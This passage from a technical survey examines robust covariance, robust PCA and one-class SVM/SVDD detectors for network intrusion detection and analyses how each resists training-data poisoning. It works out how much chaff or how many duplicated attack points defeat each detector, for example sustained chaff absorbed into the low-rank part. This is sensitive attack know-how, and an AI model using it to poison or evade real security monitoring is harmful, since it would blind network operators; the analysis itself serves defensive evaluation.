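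Li and Jin (2026), in *Initial Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, choose the subset size *h* from the data. For each candidate *h*, they record the distance of the nearest point outside the subset. That distance peaks when the subset contains the genuine points and the next candidates are distant outliers, so they choose the *h* at the first clear peak. They prove that on clean data the share of points kept tends to one as the sample grows. Their theorem for contaminated data covers a small amount of poison at a single point. Chaff that merges gradually into normal traffic might leave no gap for the rule to detect.

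### When there are many features

Rousseeuw proposed the minimum volume ellipsoid (MVE), the smallest ellipsoid that contains *h* points, alongside the MCD. The two have the same breakdown point, but the MCD has largely replaced the MVE because the MVE is harder to compute and its estimates are not normally distributed even in large samples.

The orthogonalized Gnanadesikan–Kettenring (OGK) estimator avoids searching through subsets. It relies on the identity

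cov(X, Y) = ¼ [var(X + Y) − var(X − Y)]

and replaces each variance with a robust one, such as the squared MAD. In the two-feature example without chaff, the variances of the sum and the difference are 3.8 and 0.2, which gives the correct covariance of 0.9. A matrix filled in pair by pair may imply a negative variance in some direction. OGK therefore finds the matrix's eigenvectors, measures the robust variance of the data along each one, and rebuilds the matrix from those. It is fast, but the result depends somewhat on the choice of axes, so it is not affine-equivariant.

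Random starts are less likely to be clean as *d* grows. With 41 features, FAST-MCD starts from 42 points, and if 20% of the data is poisoned, the chance that all 42 are clean is less than one in ten thousand. A thousand starts would have only about an 8% chance of including a clean one, although C-steps can sometimes recover from a contaminated start. DetMCD, a deterministic version, replaces the random starts with six robust preliminary estimates, including OGK, and applies C-steps to each. DetMCD is also less sensitive than FAST-MCD to poison concentrated at one point.

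The ordinary MCD also needs enough data. It cannot work at all unless *h* is larger than *d*, and *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* recommends at least five observations per feature. Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2017), in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, removed this limit with a method called MRCD. It minimizes the determinant of

ρT + (1 − ρ)c S_H,

where S_H is the covariance of the subset, *c* is the consistency factor and *T* is a fixed, well-behaved target such as the identity matrix. The weight ρ is positive only when regularization is needed. According to *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD* (2020), the usual rule keeps the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance at or below 50.

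That limit can weaken a network detector. Suppose 41 standardized link counts mostly rise and fall together, with a variance of 35 in the leading direction and 0.01 in the direction that varies least. Reducing the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance to 50 with an identity target requires a ρ of about 0.41, which raises the smallest variance to 0.42. An event that was 10 standard deviations out in that direction is then only 1.5 out. Attacks that break the usual correlations show up in these low-variance directions.

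### Robust covariance in intrusion detection

Shyu, Chen and colleagues described an early application in *A Novel Anomaly Detection Scheme Based on Principal Component Classifier* (2003). They removed the 0.5% of training points with the largest ordinary Mahalanobis distances, recomputed the covariance, and ran PCA on the resulting correlation matrix. Each connection then got two scores, either of which could raise an alarm. The first summed the squared, standardized positions along the five leading components, which explained about half of the variance, so it responded to extreme values. The second did the same for the six or seven components with variances below 0.2, so it responded to departures from the usual correlations between features.

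They tested the classifier on KDD Cup 1999, a public collection of labelled network connections, using its 34 numeric features. In each of five runs, they trained it on 5,000 normal connections and tested it on 92,279 normal ones and 39,674 attacks. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, the classifier detected 98.94% of the attacks, and the actual false-positive rate was 0.92%. A nearest-neighbour detector caught 58% at the same setting. The local outlier factor, which compares each point's density with that of its neighbours, caught almost none at 1% but 98.7% at 4%.

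These results do not show resistance to poisoning. Shyu and colleagues trained only on connections labelled normal, so the trimming never had to remove an attack, although they concluded that the method would also work on unlabelled data. The trimming is open to masking because it uses ordinary Mahalanobis distances. With 34 features, the squared distances of the training points average about 34. A tight clump of poison that makes up a fraction ε of the training data has a squared distance of at most (1 − ε)/ε, which falls below 34 once ε passes 2.9%. Above that fraction, the clump is closer to the centre than the average connection, and trimming removes genuine points first.

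The data set also has faults. Its traffic is simulated, and about four fifths of the records in the part that Shyu and colleagues used are attacks, mostly from two kinds of flood that generate thousands of nearly identical connections. A high overall detection rate is therefore weak evidence that the classifier catches rarer attacks. Only 414 of the test attacks were probes, in which someone scans a network for weaknesses, and the classifier caught 41% of them at the 1% setting. The official test set follows a different distribution from the training set, so Shyu and colleagues drew both their training and test data from the official training set, which made the task easier.

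*Bootstrap and MRCD Estimators in Hotelling's T2 Control Charts* tests the newer estimators in a detector that flags points with large squared Mahalanobis distances. This 2024 study first simulated 1,000 points with between 5 and 50 features, shifting the outliers by three standard deviations in every feature. Ordinary estimates worked tolerably only with 5% outliers and at most ten features. FAST-MCD missed fewer than 1% of outliers with five or ten features. With many features, it did as well at 5% and 10% contamination but missed more than 97% of outliers at higher levels. A likely reason is that random starts without outliers become increasingly rare. MRCD missed fewer than 1% of outliers in almost all settings up to 30% contamination, but did worse at 40%.

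The same study then used UNSW-NB15, a more recent data set of simulated attacks mixed with everyday traffic. The detector with ordinary estimates missed 91.7% of intrusions at an FPR of 6%, and MRCD did better than both alternatives. But the study again trained on normal records only and used the labels to help choose the alarm threshold. For FAST-MCD, the best threshold by the study's criterion allowed a nominal false-alarm rate of 25%. The study's "AUC" is the average of the detection rate and the share of normal records passed at a single threshold, so it can't be compared with the area under a full ROC curve.

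Robust covariance is now a standard tool under the name elliptic envelope. *Deep Learning-Based Cyber-Attack Detection Model for Smart Grids* (2023) uses it to find attacks on electricity networks, with the stated assumption that normal data follow a known distribution such as the Gaussian. Network traffic often has several normal patterns, such as office-hours activity and nightly backups. *Network-traffic anomaly simulation*, a guide for the robustcov software, warns that using one covariance matrix for all of them may cause legitimate patterns to be flagged as anomalies.

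*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) applies the MCD to features computed by a neural network and adds a "cellwise" version for data in which single entries, rather than whole observations, are wrong. Backbone chaff can produce such data. If an attacker adds traffic on a few links in most intervals, no clean subset of *h* intervals exists, even though most entries in the table are genuine.

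### Filtering out excess variance

The MCD relies on a compact subset of the data, but finding it exactly is computationally hard, and the simple alternatives get worse as features are added. If a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, the coordinate-wise median can be off by up to about ε standard deviations in each feature, and across d features these errors add up to about ε√d. Two 2016 papers, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues) and *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala), independently introduced fast algorithms that largely avoid this growth.

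Suppose there are 400 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 5% of the data is poison at (1, 1, …, 1). A value of 1 is unremarkable in any single feature, and the poison's distance from the centre is 20, which is typical of a genuine point. Yet the poison moves the mean by 1.0 and the coordinate-wise median by 1.3. It is easy to see only along the diagonal direction, where genuine points lie at about 0 ± 1 and every poisoned point is at 20. The poison raises the variance in that direction from 1 to 20.

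To move the mean by *s*, poisoned points that make up a fraction ε of the data must lie about *s*/ε from the clean mean, on average, in the direction of the shift. This adds roughly ε(*s*/ε)² = *s*²/ε to the variance in that direction. So if no direction has much excess variance, the mean cannot have moved far, regardless of the number of features.

The spectral filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues turns this into an algorithm. It finds the direction of largest variance. If that variance is close to what clean data would produce, the filter returns the mean. Otherwise it projects the data onto that direction, removes points from the part of the tail that is too heavy for clean data, and starts again. Later versions reduce the weights of suspicious points instead of deleting them. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) proves that suitable reductions take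 at least as much weight from poison as from genuine points in each round. For data with light tails and identity covariance, the final error is of order ε√log(1/ε) and does not depend on *d*. Some error proportional to ε is unavoidable for any estimator.

An attacker can add a few decoy points far out on both sides of the centre, along a line unrelated to the real shift. The direction of largest variance then doesn't help locate the shift. The filter removes the decoy points and recomputes the direction. Lai and colleagues instead limit the effect of distant points first, then split the space into the half with the largest variances and the half with the smallest. The ordinary mean is accurate enough in the low-variance half. They repeat the procedure in the other half until one dimension is left, where they take the median. The error of their estimate has an extra factor of √log d, which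 grows very slowly with the dimension d.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) followed up with *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, which tested the filter on simulated data with 10% contamination and 100 to 400 features. The filter's error nearly matched that of the mean of the clean points alone, while the errors of the ordinary mean and the spatial median grew with *d*. A direct implementation of the theory often removed no outliers, so they tuned the removal threshold to discard roughly a fraction ε of the points. This requires a guess at ε, much as the MCD does. On genetic data from 1,387 Europeans with added noise, the filter removed most of the noise but also some genuine samples from poorly represented regions, such as Turkey, which had four people in the dataset. A network detector could lose rare but legitimate events in the same way.

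### Do network features meet the assumptions?

These proofs assume a strong adversary that sees all the data before choosing which points to replace. They also assume that the clean data are independent draws from one distribution, and that removing any small fraction of them barely changes their mean or covariance. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) says that every known algorithm of this kind relies on the second condition or a variant of it. Gaussian data satisfy it in large enough samples. But traffic volumes often have heavy tails, with a few huge transfers accounting for much of the variance, and successive intervals depend on each other and on the time of day. Shyu and colleagues expected normality to fail on their data, so they set their thresholds from observed scores.

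The strongest bound on the mean also requires a known covariance, so that the filter can distinguish excess variance from ordinary variance. On a backbone network, the daily traffic cycle produces large variance in one direction even without an attack. A filter designed for equal variance in all directions would first discard the busiest and quietest hours.

A Mahalanobis detector has to estimate the covariance, which takes far more data than estimating the mean. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theoretical sample sizes are *d*/ε² for the mean and *d*²/ε² for the covariance. With *d* = 41 links and ε = 5%, that is 16 weeks of ten-minute intervals for the mean and almost 13 years for the covariance. The 2017 simulations produced good covariance estimates from only 0.5*d*/ε² samples, or about eight weeks here, but they used independent Gaussian data.

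A weaker theorem from the same follow-up drops the Gaussian assumption and requires only that the variance in every direction be at most σ². The error is then of order σ√ε. This assumption suits traffic data better, but the error can again depend on the dimension *d*. If all 41 standardized link counts rise and fall together, the largest variance approaches *d* = 41, so σ approaches √*d*.

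## Low-rank plus sparse decomposition of network traffic

Low-rank plus sparse decomposition splits the table of link counts into a simple, regular part and a part with few non-zero entries. If chaff along one flow has changed only three of an interval's 41 link counts, the decomposition can still use the other 38, whereas most of the estimators in the previous section keep or discount the interval as a whole.

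Researchers call this decomposition robust PCA, a name it shares with an older family of methods. Those methods either run PCA on a robust covariance matrix or, like projection-pursuit robust PCA, look for the directions in which a robust measure of spread is largest. They return only a few directions, while the decomposition also returns a map of the entries that don't fit its directions. The two approaches rest on different assumptions, so evidence for one does not support the other.

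### Principal component pursuit

Let Y hold a week of counts, with one row for each of 41 links and one column for each of 1,008 ten-minute intervals. Ideally, the operator would find the matrix L of lowest rank and the matrix S with the fewest non-zero entries that add up to Y. The rank is the number of independent patterns it takes to build L, so a daily rhythm that all links share gives a low rank. This search is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, replaced it with a convex problem, which has no false minima to trap a solver:

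minimize ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = Y.

They named it principal component pursuit (PCP). According to *Robust Subspace Learning* (2017), Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed the same program in parallel.

The norm ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S. Ordinary PCA minimizes the sum of squared residuals, so one residual of 80 adds as much to the sum as 6,400 residuals of 1, and its directions shift to reduce that residual. In PCP, the same residual adds only 80 to ‖S‖₁. The nuclear norm ‖L‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of L. Each singular value measures the size of one pattern, and the number of non-zero singular values is the rank. Penalizing their sum sets the small ones to exactly zero, just as penalizing ‖S‖₁ sets most entries of S to zero.

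The weight λ sets the penalty on entries in S relative to patterns in L. Candès and colleagues use λ = 1/√max(n₁, n₂) for an n₁ × n₂ matrix, which gives 0.031 for this week of traffic.

Their solver alternates between the two parts. Its basic operation is shrinkage, which moves every number towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. Shrinking 10, 2 and −5 by 3 gives 7, 0 and −2. Start with S and a correction matrix W at zero, choose a step size τ, and repeat:

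1. Shrink the singular values of Y − S + W by τ and rebuild the matrix. This is the new L.
2. Shrink the entries of Y − L + W by λτ. This is the new S.
3. Add Y − L − S to W.

The solver stops when L + S matches Y almost exactly. W accumulates the mismatch, so a persistent discrepancy pushes harder in each round. (The 2009 preprint writes μ for 1/τ but misprints the two thresholds as μ and λμ.)

The first step takes the most computing time. Processing a 200-frame surveillance video took 806 rounds and 43 minutes on a desktop computer of the time. *Conformalized Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2026) contrasts convex methods like PCP with newer nonconvex ones, which save time by writing L as a product of two thin matrices.

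### When the split is unique

A matrix with a single non-zero entry is both low-rank and sparse, so no method can decide which part it belongs to. The recovery theorem of Candès and colleagues excludes such cases with two conditions.

The first is incoherence, which means that the patterns in L are spread over many links and many intervals. If L has rank *r*, let U hold its patterns across links and V its patterns over time. The condition with parameter μ is

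‖Uᵀeᵢ‖² ≤ μr/n₁, ‖Vᵀeⱼ‖² ≤ μr/n₂ and |(UVᵀ)ᵢⱼ| ≤ √(μr/(n₁n₂))

for every link *i* and interval *j*, where eᵢ picks out a single row. Perfectly even patterns have μ = 1. With 41 links, a single normal pattern that appears on only one link needs μ of at least 41, and it is hard to tell from corruption.

The second condition is that the corrupted entries are in random positions, with every set of *m* positions equally likely. The corrupted entries can have any size and sign.

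Write N for the larger dimension of the matrix and *n* for the smaller. PCP then recovers both parts exactly, with probability at least 1 − cN⁻¹⁰, if

rank(L) ≤ ρᵣ n / (μ (log N)²) and m ≤ ρₛ nN,

where *c*, ρᵣ and ρₛ are fixed constants. The striking part is the second bound, since it allows a constant share of all entries to be wrong by any amount.

The first bound is the problem for a backbone network. With *n* = 41 and N = 1,008, n/(log N)² is 0.86, so the theorem would cover four normal patterns only if ρᵣ were at least 4.7. Candès and colleagues don't give a value for ρᵣ. PCP may still work on such a network, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

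The assumption that corrupted entries are randomly placed fits an attack less well. Chaff affects the links its flow crosses during intervals the attacker picks, so the corrupted entries form a block. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved a recovery guarantee that doesn't assume random placement. As Candès and colleagues restate it for a square matrix, recovery is certain if the largest number of corrupted entries in any column, multiplied by √(μr/n), is below 1/12. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with four perfectly even patterns, the guarantee allows at most one corrupted entry per column. Chaff in a flow that crosses two links exceeds that limit.

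The model also assumes that corruption adds to the true value. This is true of chaff, but a spoofed sensor reading replaces the true value. In *Robust Principal Component Completion*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to handle replaced values by estimating which positions are corrupted. They tested it on video and hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each pixel.

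### Whole intervals as outliers

If an attacker corrupts every count in some intervals, S has full columns and PCP fails. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, changed the penalty to handle this case:

minimize ‖L‖∗ + λ‖C‖₁,₂ subject to L + C = Y,

where ‖C‖₁,₂ is the sum of the lengths of the columns of C. A column therefore tends to be either entirely zero or an outlier. Transposing Y gives the same treatment to links that are wrong all week.

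Their theorem puts no randomness on the corruption. The attacker may choose which intervals to corrupt and what to put in them. If γ is the fraction of corrupted columns, outlier pursuit finds the exact normal subspace, and every outlier that lies outside it, as long as

γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μr).

With four perfectly even patterns, γ can be up to 1.8%, or 18 intervals in a week.

Without further assumptions, no algorithm can tolerate a poisoned fraction larger than 1/(*r* + 1). Suppose the genuine intervals fall into *r* equal groups, each along its own direction. If an attacker adds another group of the same size along a new direction, no algorithm can tell which of the *r* + 1 groups is fake. With four patterns, this attack takes 20% of the data, which is far more than the theorem guarantees can be tolerated.

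Real link counts also contain noise, and the theorem for noisy data is much weaker. It replaces 9/121 with 9/1024, so it tolerates only two corrupted intervals in a week. It also allows an error in L of up to 10√n times the total size of the noise, where *n* is the number of intervals, which is a factor of 317 for this week of traffic.

*D-SLR* (Szolnoky, 2026) reduces the computation needed for this kind of split. It stores some rows of a matrix exactly, fits a low-rank approximation to the rest, and needs only three singular value decompositions. Its tests include network traffic, but it is designed for compression. It chooses the rows whose removal most improves the approximation and does not try to identify which rows an attacker altered.

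### Backbone flows and attack packets

An operator who sees odd counts on three links wants to know which flow caused them. Mardani, Mateos and Giannakis (2012), in *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices with Application to Unveiling Traffic Anomalies*, built the routing into the model:

Y = X + RA + E.

Here X is normal link traffic, E is noise, and A holds the anomalies, with one row per flow. The routing matrix R has a 1 wherever a flow crosses a link. The solver penalizes the nuclear norm of X and the absolute values in A, on the assumption that anomalies are brief and affect few flows at once.

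There are usually more flows than links, which makes A harder to recover. In simulations with random routing matrices, the relative error in A was below 0.01% with half as many links as flows, about 8% with a third as many, and 63% with a fifth.

The real data came from three weeks of traffic in December 2008 on Internet2, a US backbone with 11 nodes, 41 links and 121 flows. At one threshold, the method detected 93% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 4%, and its ROC curve was clearly better than that of the PCA-subspace detector. Both rates are calculated per flow and per five-minute interval, so a 4% rate across 121 flows means about five false alarms every five minutes, too many for anyone to investigate.

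The experiment also lacked an independent list of true anomalies. The traffic was unlabelled, so Mardani and colleagues ran PCP on the flow measurements and counted the large spikes in the sparse part as true anomalies. The experiment shows that their method can recover from link counts what PCP finds in the flows, but it can't reveal anomalies that PCP puts in the low-rank part, because the list omits them.

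A second paper, *Dynamic Anomalography* (Mardani, Mateos and Giannakis, 2012), describes a method that updates the estimates as each measurement arrives. On the same network, it detected about 72% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1.1% after a week of learning. In a simulation with 52 links, it detected every anomaly on a flow that shared its link with two others, but only 83% on a flow whose four links each carried 22 to 35 others. An attacker who can choose a flow would therefore choose one that shares its links with many others.

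*Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks* (Paffenroth, Kay and Servi, 2018) applies the decomposition to individual packets. It uses the DARPA intrusion data from Lincoln Laboratory, in which an attacker sweeps a network for live addresses, probes for machines running a service called sadmind, and then exploits a flaw in that service. The matrix has 8,322 packets and 94 features, nearly all of which are yes-or-no entries for addresses, ports and protocols.

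They ran the decomposition on traffic from before the first attack and used the column space of L to represent normal traffic. To score a later packet, they projected it onto that subspace and raised an alarm if any entry of the residual exceeded a threshold. Ordinary PCA missed most of the attack packets. PCP with the textbook λ of 0.011 raised alarms on many normal packets, because the column space of L had too few dimensions to describe them.

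So they tuned λ on labelled attacks from the first two stages and settled on 0.157. A larger λ penalizes S more heavily and leaves more in L, whose rank rose from 8 at λ = 0.02 to their maximum of 40 at λ = 0.15. The tuned detector also had the best ROC curve on the third stage, which they had not used for tuning. This is good evidence that the textbook λ can be wrong for detection, but the training traffic contained no attack, so the results are not evidence about poisoning.

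### Sustained chaff looks like normal traffic

In the surveillance video, PCP put moving pedestrians in S and the static scene in L. One person who stood still throughout ended up in L with the background. An attacker can likewise get chaff into L by sending it for long enough.

Let *r* be the link vector of the attacker's flow, with a 1 for each of the *k* links the flow crosses and 0 elsewhere, and let *c* be the vector whose entry *c*(*t*) is the chaff sent in interval *t*. The chaff adds the matrix *rc*ᵀ to Y. This matrix has rank one because every column is a multiple of *r*, and its only nonzero singular value is √k‖c‖, the product of the lengths of *r* and *c*.

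Take chaff of constant height *h* in *d* intervals. Placing it in L adds at most h√(kd) to the objective, since the nuclear norm of a sum is never more than the sum of the nuclear norms. Placing it in S costs λhkd. The height cancels, and L is cheaper as soon as

kd > 1/λ² = max(n₁, n₂).

The table gives both penalties per unit of height for a flow that crosses three of the 41 links, using the standard λ and a week of ten-minute intervals.

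| Duration of chaff | Cost in L | Cost in S | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (12 intervals) | 6.0 | 1.1 | S |
| 56 hours (336 intervals) | 31.7 | 31.7 | Equal |
| 84 hours (504 intervals) | 38.9 | 47.6 | L |

If two hours of chaff don't resemble a pattern already in L, they go to S, however heavy they are, and the operator sees them as an anomaly, as intended. Chaff that lasts half the week adds less to the objective that the decomposition minimizes if it goes to L instead. If L absorbs it as a separate pattern, the flow's link vector becomes part of the normal subspace, and a later flood along that flow leaves no residual, whatever its size.

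When there are more intervals than links, the break-even point is a fraction 1/*k* of the window, where *k* is the number of links the flow crosses. A longer window therefore raises the break-even point in hours but not as a fraction. The fraction is 17% for six links and 33% for three, both far more than the 2.4% at which the M-estimators of covariance can break down on 41 links. If the amount of chaff per interval, *c*, varies, the poisoning counts as (Σc)²/Σc² intervals. For example, if half the poisoned intervals carry three times as much chaff as the other half, the effective duration is 80% of the real one.

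Chaff adds even less to the nuclear norm of L when it follows an existing traffic pattern. Suppose normal traffic has one strong pattern, equal on all 41 links, and the chaff on three links rises and falls with it. The rank of L stays the same, and the chaff adds about 3/√41, or 0.47, per unit of its length ‖c‖, instead of √3, or 1.73. Mardani and colleagues list this as a case in which the split is not unique. Nelson's locally informed attacker partly achieves this by timing chaff to busy periods.

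Paffenroth and colleagues' tuned λ reduces 1/λ² from 8,322 at the textbook value to 41. If poisoned packets share four unusual feature values, assigning them to L gives a lower objective value than assigning them to the sparse part once there are 11 of them, compared with 2,081 at the textbook value. The setting that best separated attacks from normal packets would therefore let an attacker poison the training step with about 1/200 as many packets.

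The same comparison applies to the other methods:

- In the routing model, chaff costs one entry of A per interval however many links it crosses. With the weights that Mardani and colleagues used for online detection on Internet2, the low-rank part becomes cheaper after 4*k* intervals. For three links that is 12 five-minute intervals, or one hour. This holds for the objective minimized over a whole window, and the online version may adapt more slowly.
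- In outlier pursuit, the break-even point doesn't depend on *k*. With λ set to tolerate 18 bad intervals, as Xu and colleagues recommend, it comes at 98 intervals, or about 16 hours.

These are comparisons of objective values, and the solver may also split the chaff between the low-rank and sparse parts. None of the traffic studies above tested the method on poisoned training data.

Better algorithms would not remove the difficulty, because the problem's definition allows sustained chaff to be correctly placed in L. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) gives a low-memory method for finding the two parts, provided that Y is the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one. Normal traffic plus one sustained stream of chaff meets this condition, with the chaff in L and the rank of L increased by one.

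Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*, observe that most work on robust PCA assumes random corruption. They determine exactly when an adversary who adds data points can prevent recovery of the normal subspace. If that subspace has k dimensions and the data has no noise, the attacker needs as many points as there are clean points outside the (k − 1)-dimensional subspace that contains the most clean points. This number depends on the rarest legitimate pattern, and more clean data that fits the other patterns does not raise it. For example, if a weekly backup creates its own pattern in 12 intervals and the other 996 intervals fit the remaining patterns, 12 added intervals are enough to defeat every algorithm at least half the time.

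### Robust autoencoders

L can only represent patterns that add together linearly. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them, so it can also learn curved patterns. Zhou and Paffenroth (2017), in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, put one in place of the nuclear norm. They split the data X into L + S and minimize

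‖L − D(E(L))‖ + λ‖S‖₁,

where E compresses and D reconstructs. Training alternates as in PCP. The program subtracts the current S from X, trains the network on the remainder, and replaces L with the reconstruction. It then shrinks X − L to get the new S. A second version penalizes the length of each row of S, where a row is one image or packet, so it marks whole examples as outliers.

Zhou and Paffenroth tested the second version on 4,859 images of the handwritten digit 4, mixed with 265 images of other digits. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are outliers with the share of outliers flagged, was 0.64. Isolation forest, which scores points by how easily random splits isolate them, reached 0.37. They used the labels to choose the best setting for each method, which an operator without labels could not do. They left attacks in network data to future work. *Robust,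 Deep and Inductive Anomaly Detection* (Chalapathy et al., 2017) presents a similar autoencoder that can also score new data after training.

The robust autoencoder has no recovery theorem, and its objective is not convex, so training may settle on a poor solution. It also relies on the assumption that noise and outliers are "essentially incompressible", which Zhou and Paffenroth call their key insight. This assumption is plausible for 265 assorted digits but not for 265 copies of the same 7, which would be easy to compress. An attacker who repeats one kind of chaff supplies similarly compressible data.

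## Outlier allowances in one-class SVMs and support vector data description

The robust estimators above model normal data with a centre, a covariance matrix or a subspace. One-class methods instead draw a boundary around it, and the outlier allowance ν lets some training points fall outside that boundary with a penalty.

### Two boundaries with the same allowance

A one-class SVM measures the similarity of two events with a kernel *k*. The kernel corresponds to a map φ into a space with many dimensions, where k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, look in that space for the flat surface that separates the data from the origin by the widest margin:

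minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σξᵢ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here *n* is the number of training points, *w* sets the direction of the surface and ρ is a threshold. The detector raises an alarm when an event's score, w·φ(x), is below ρ. The slack variable ξᵢ is the amount by which training point *i*'s score falls below ρ, and each unit of slack adds 1/(νn) to the objective being minimized.

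Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin (2004) describe in *Support Vector Data Description*, fits the smallest sphere, with centre *a* and radius *R*:

minimize R² + C Σξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Setting C = 1/(νn) gives the sphere the same outlier allowance as the one-class SVM. With a Gaussian kernel, the two methods produce the same boundary, because every φ(x) has length 1 and the distance from *a* depends only on *a*·φ(x).

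### Deriving the ν-property

Give each training point a Lagrange multiplier αᵢ for its constraint. At the solution of the one-class SVM, the derivatives of the Lagrangian are zero, which yields three conditions:

- From *w*: w = Σαᵢφ(xᵢ), so αᵢ is the weight of point *i* in the boundary.
- From ρ: Σαᵢ = 1.
- From ξᵢ: 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn), and αᵢ equals the upper limit whenever ξᵢ > 0.

Points strictly inside the boundary have zero weight. The points with positive weight, called support vectors, lie on the boundary or outside it.

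Every point outside the boundary has a weight of exactly 1/(νn). The weights add up to 1, so at most νn points can be outside. Since no weight exceeds 1/(νn), at least νn points must have nonzero weight, and these points are the support vectors. Hence ν is an upper bound on the fraction of training points outside the boundary and a lower bound on the fraction that are support vectors. Schölkopf and colleagues also proved that, for independent data from a continuous distribution and a kernel such as the Gaussian, both fractions approach ν as the data set grows.

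With *n* = 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05, at most 50 points lie outside the boundary, at least 50 are support vectors, and no point has a weight above 0.02. Twenty poisoned points can therefore have at most 40% of the total weight, but 50 could have all of it.

An attacker can exploit the same property. If several training points are identical, either all of them are outside the boundary or none are. If 51 of the 1,000 training points are copies of the planned attack, they cannot all be outside, so none are, and the attack passes whatever the kernel.

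### A cap on weight is not a cap on distance

Each point's pull on the centre of an SVDD sphere is its weight multiplied by its distance from the centre. Without a kernel, φ(x) is just *x*, so the distance has no limit.

For a given centre, the best radius leaves about νn points outside. The objective is then

R² + (1/νn) Σ(dᵢ² − R²),

summed over those νn points, with dᵢ their distance from the centre. This simplifies to the mean of their squared distances. SVDD therefore puts the centre where the νn most distant points are as close as possible on average. The minimum covariance determinant does the reverse and uses only the points nearest the centre.

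The table shows the effect on the single link when genuine readings follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Each training set has 1,000 readings, and ν is 0.05.

| Training data | Range that SVDD accepts |
|---|---|
| All genuine | 80 to 120 |
| One reading at 1,800 | 83 to 144 |
| 20 readings at 180 | 81 to 156 |
| 50 readings at 180 | 80 to 180 |

In the third row, only 2% of the data is poisoned, well within the 5% allowance, and all 20 poisoned readings fall outside the boundary. They still raise the upper limit past 150, so the detector misses the flood from the earlier example. A single reading of 18,000 would raise the limit to about 790. In this form, SVDD has a breakdown point of 1/*n*, the same as the mean.

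A Gaussian kernel removes the problem of distance, since no φ(x) is longer than 1, but an attacker can still get an attack accepted by placing enough copies of it far from all genuine data. The *m* copies have a similarity of 1 to each other and almost 0 to everything else. While they are outside the boundary, each has the full weight of 1/(νn), so they all score m/(νn). Once that score reaches ρ, the boundary includes them. If ρ is 0.3 after refitting, 15 copies are enough in the example with 1,000 points, instead of 51. Narrow kernels tend to give a low ρ, so the attack needs fewer copies.

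The Gaussian boundary encloses the copies in a small separate region and excludes the space between them and normal traffic. To exploit this weakness, the attacker has to send training data that closely resembles the later attack.

### Choosing ν

A larger ν makes poisoning more expensive but raises more false alarms. For 1,000 training points, and a week of 2,016 five-minute intervals without an attack, the figures are roughly these:

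| ν | Most points outside | Weight cap | Copies that always pass | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 11 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.02 | 51 | 101 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.01 | 101 | 202 |

The last column assumes clean training data and uses the result that the fraction outside approaches ν. An operator who sets ν to 0.001 to avoid false alarms lets a single outlying point stay outside, and two copies of an attack then stretch the boundary to include them. The default ν in scikit-learn's widely used *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM* is much higher, at 0.5, which allows half of the training data to fall outside.

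Legitimate but rare events also use up the allowance. Suppose the boundary can leave out up to 50 training points, and a weekly backup produces 12 intervals unlike any others, which stay outside it. Only 38 more points can be left out, so 39 copies of an attack are enough to get it accepted. The operator also gets false alarms during every backup.

### How many points does it take in practice?

Bhargava's 2019 Purdue University dissertation, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, estimates how many training points an attacker must add before the detector accepts one fixed event, such as a large purchase on a stolen card. Each added point lies further out than the event. The expected number needed is νn minus the number of training points already further out than the event.

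To estimate how many genuine points lie further out than the attack without knowing the attack, Bhargava assumed that the points' distances from the boundary follow a normal distribution. With 700 training points and ν = 0.02, for example, the allowance is 14 points. If the attack lies 2.5 standard deviations from the mean distance, about four genuine points are further out, so the attacker needs to add about ten.

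Bhargava checked the estimate by attacking five data sets: two of network intrusions, and one each of card fraud, thyroid disease and Yahoo service metrics. Each test used 700 normal points and a ν between 0.01 and 0.08, chosen so that the detector caught every attack before poisoning. An attacker with full knowledge of the data and the model placed points by gradient descent. A second method that took less computation placed them further and further beyond the boundary.

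| Kernel | Points needed, gradient descent | Points needed, cheaper method |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Linear | 3.4 | 9.9 |
| Polynomial | 8.7 | 9.4 |

On average, gradient descent needed to poison 0.76% of the training data, and the method that used less computation needed 1.22%. The estimate was close to the second figure, so it overstated how much poisoning the better-informed attacker needed. An attack that started close to the boundary could succeed with a single poisoned point.

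These counts are good evidence that a small ν gives little protection, because each comes from a successful attack. They are weaker evidence of the minimum number of points an attack needs, since a better attack might need fewer. They also provide little evidence about whether the percentage stays the same on larger data sets, because there were only 700 training points.

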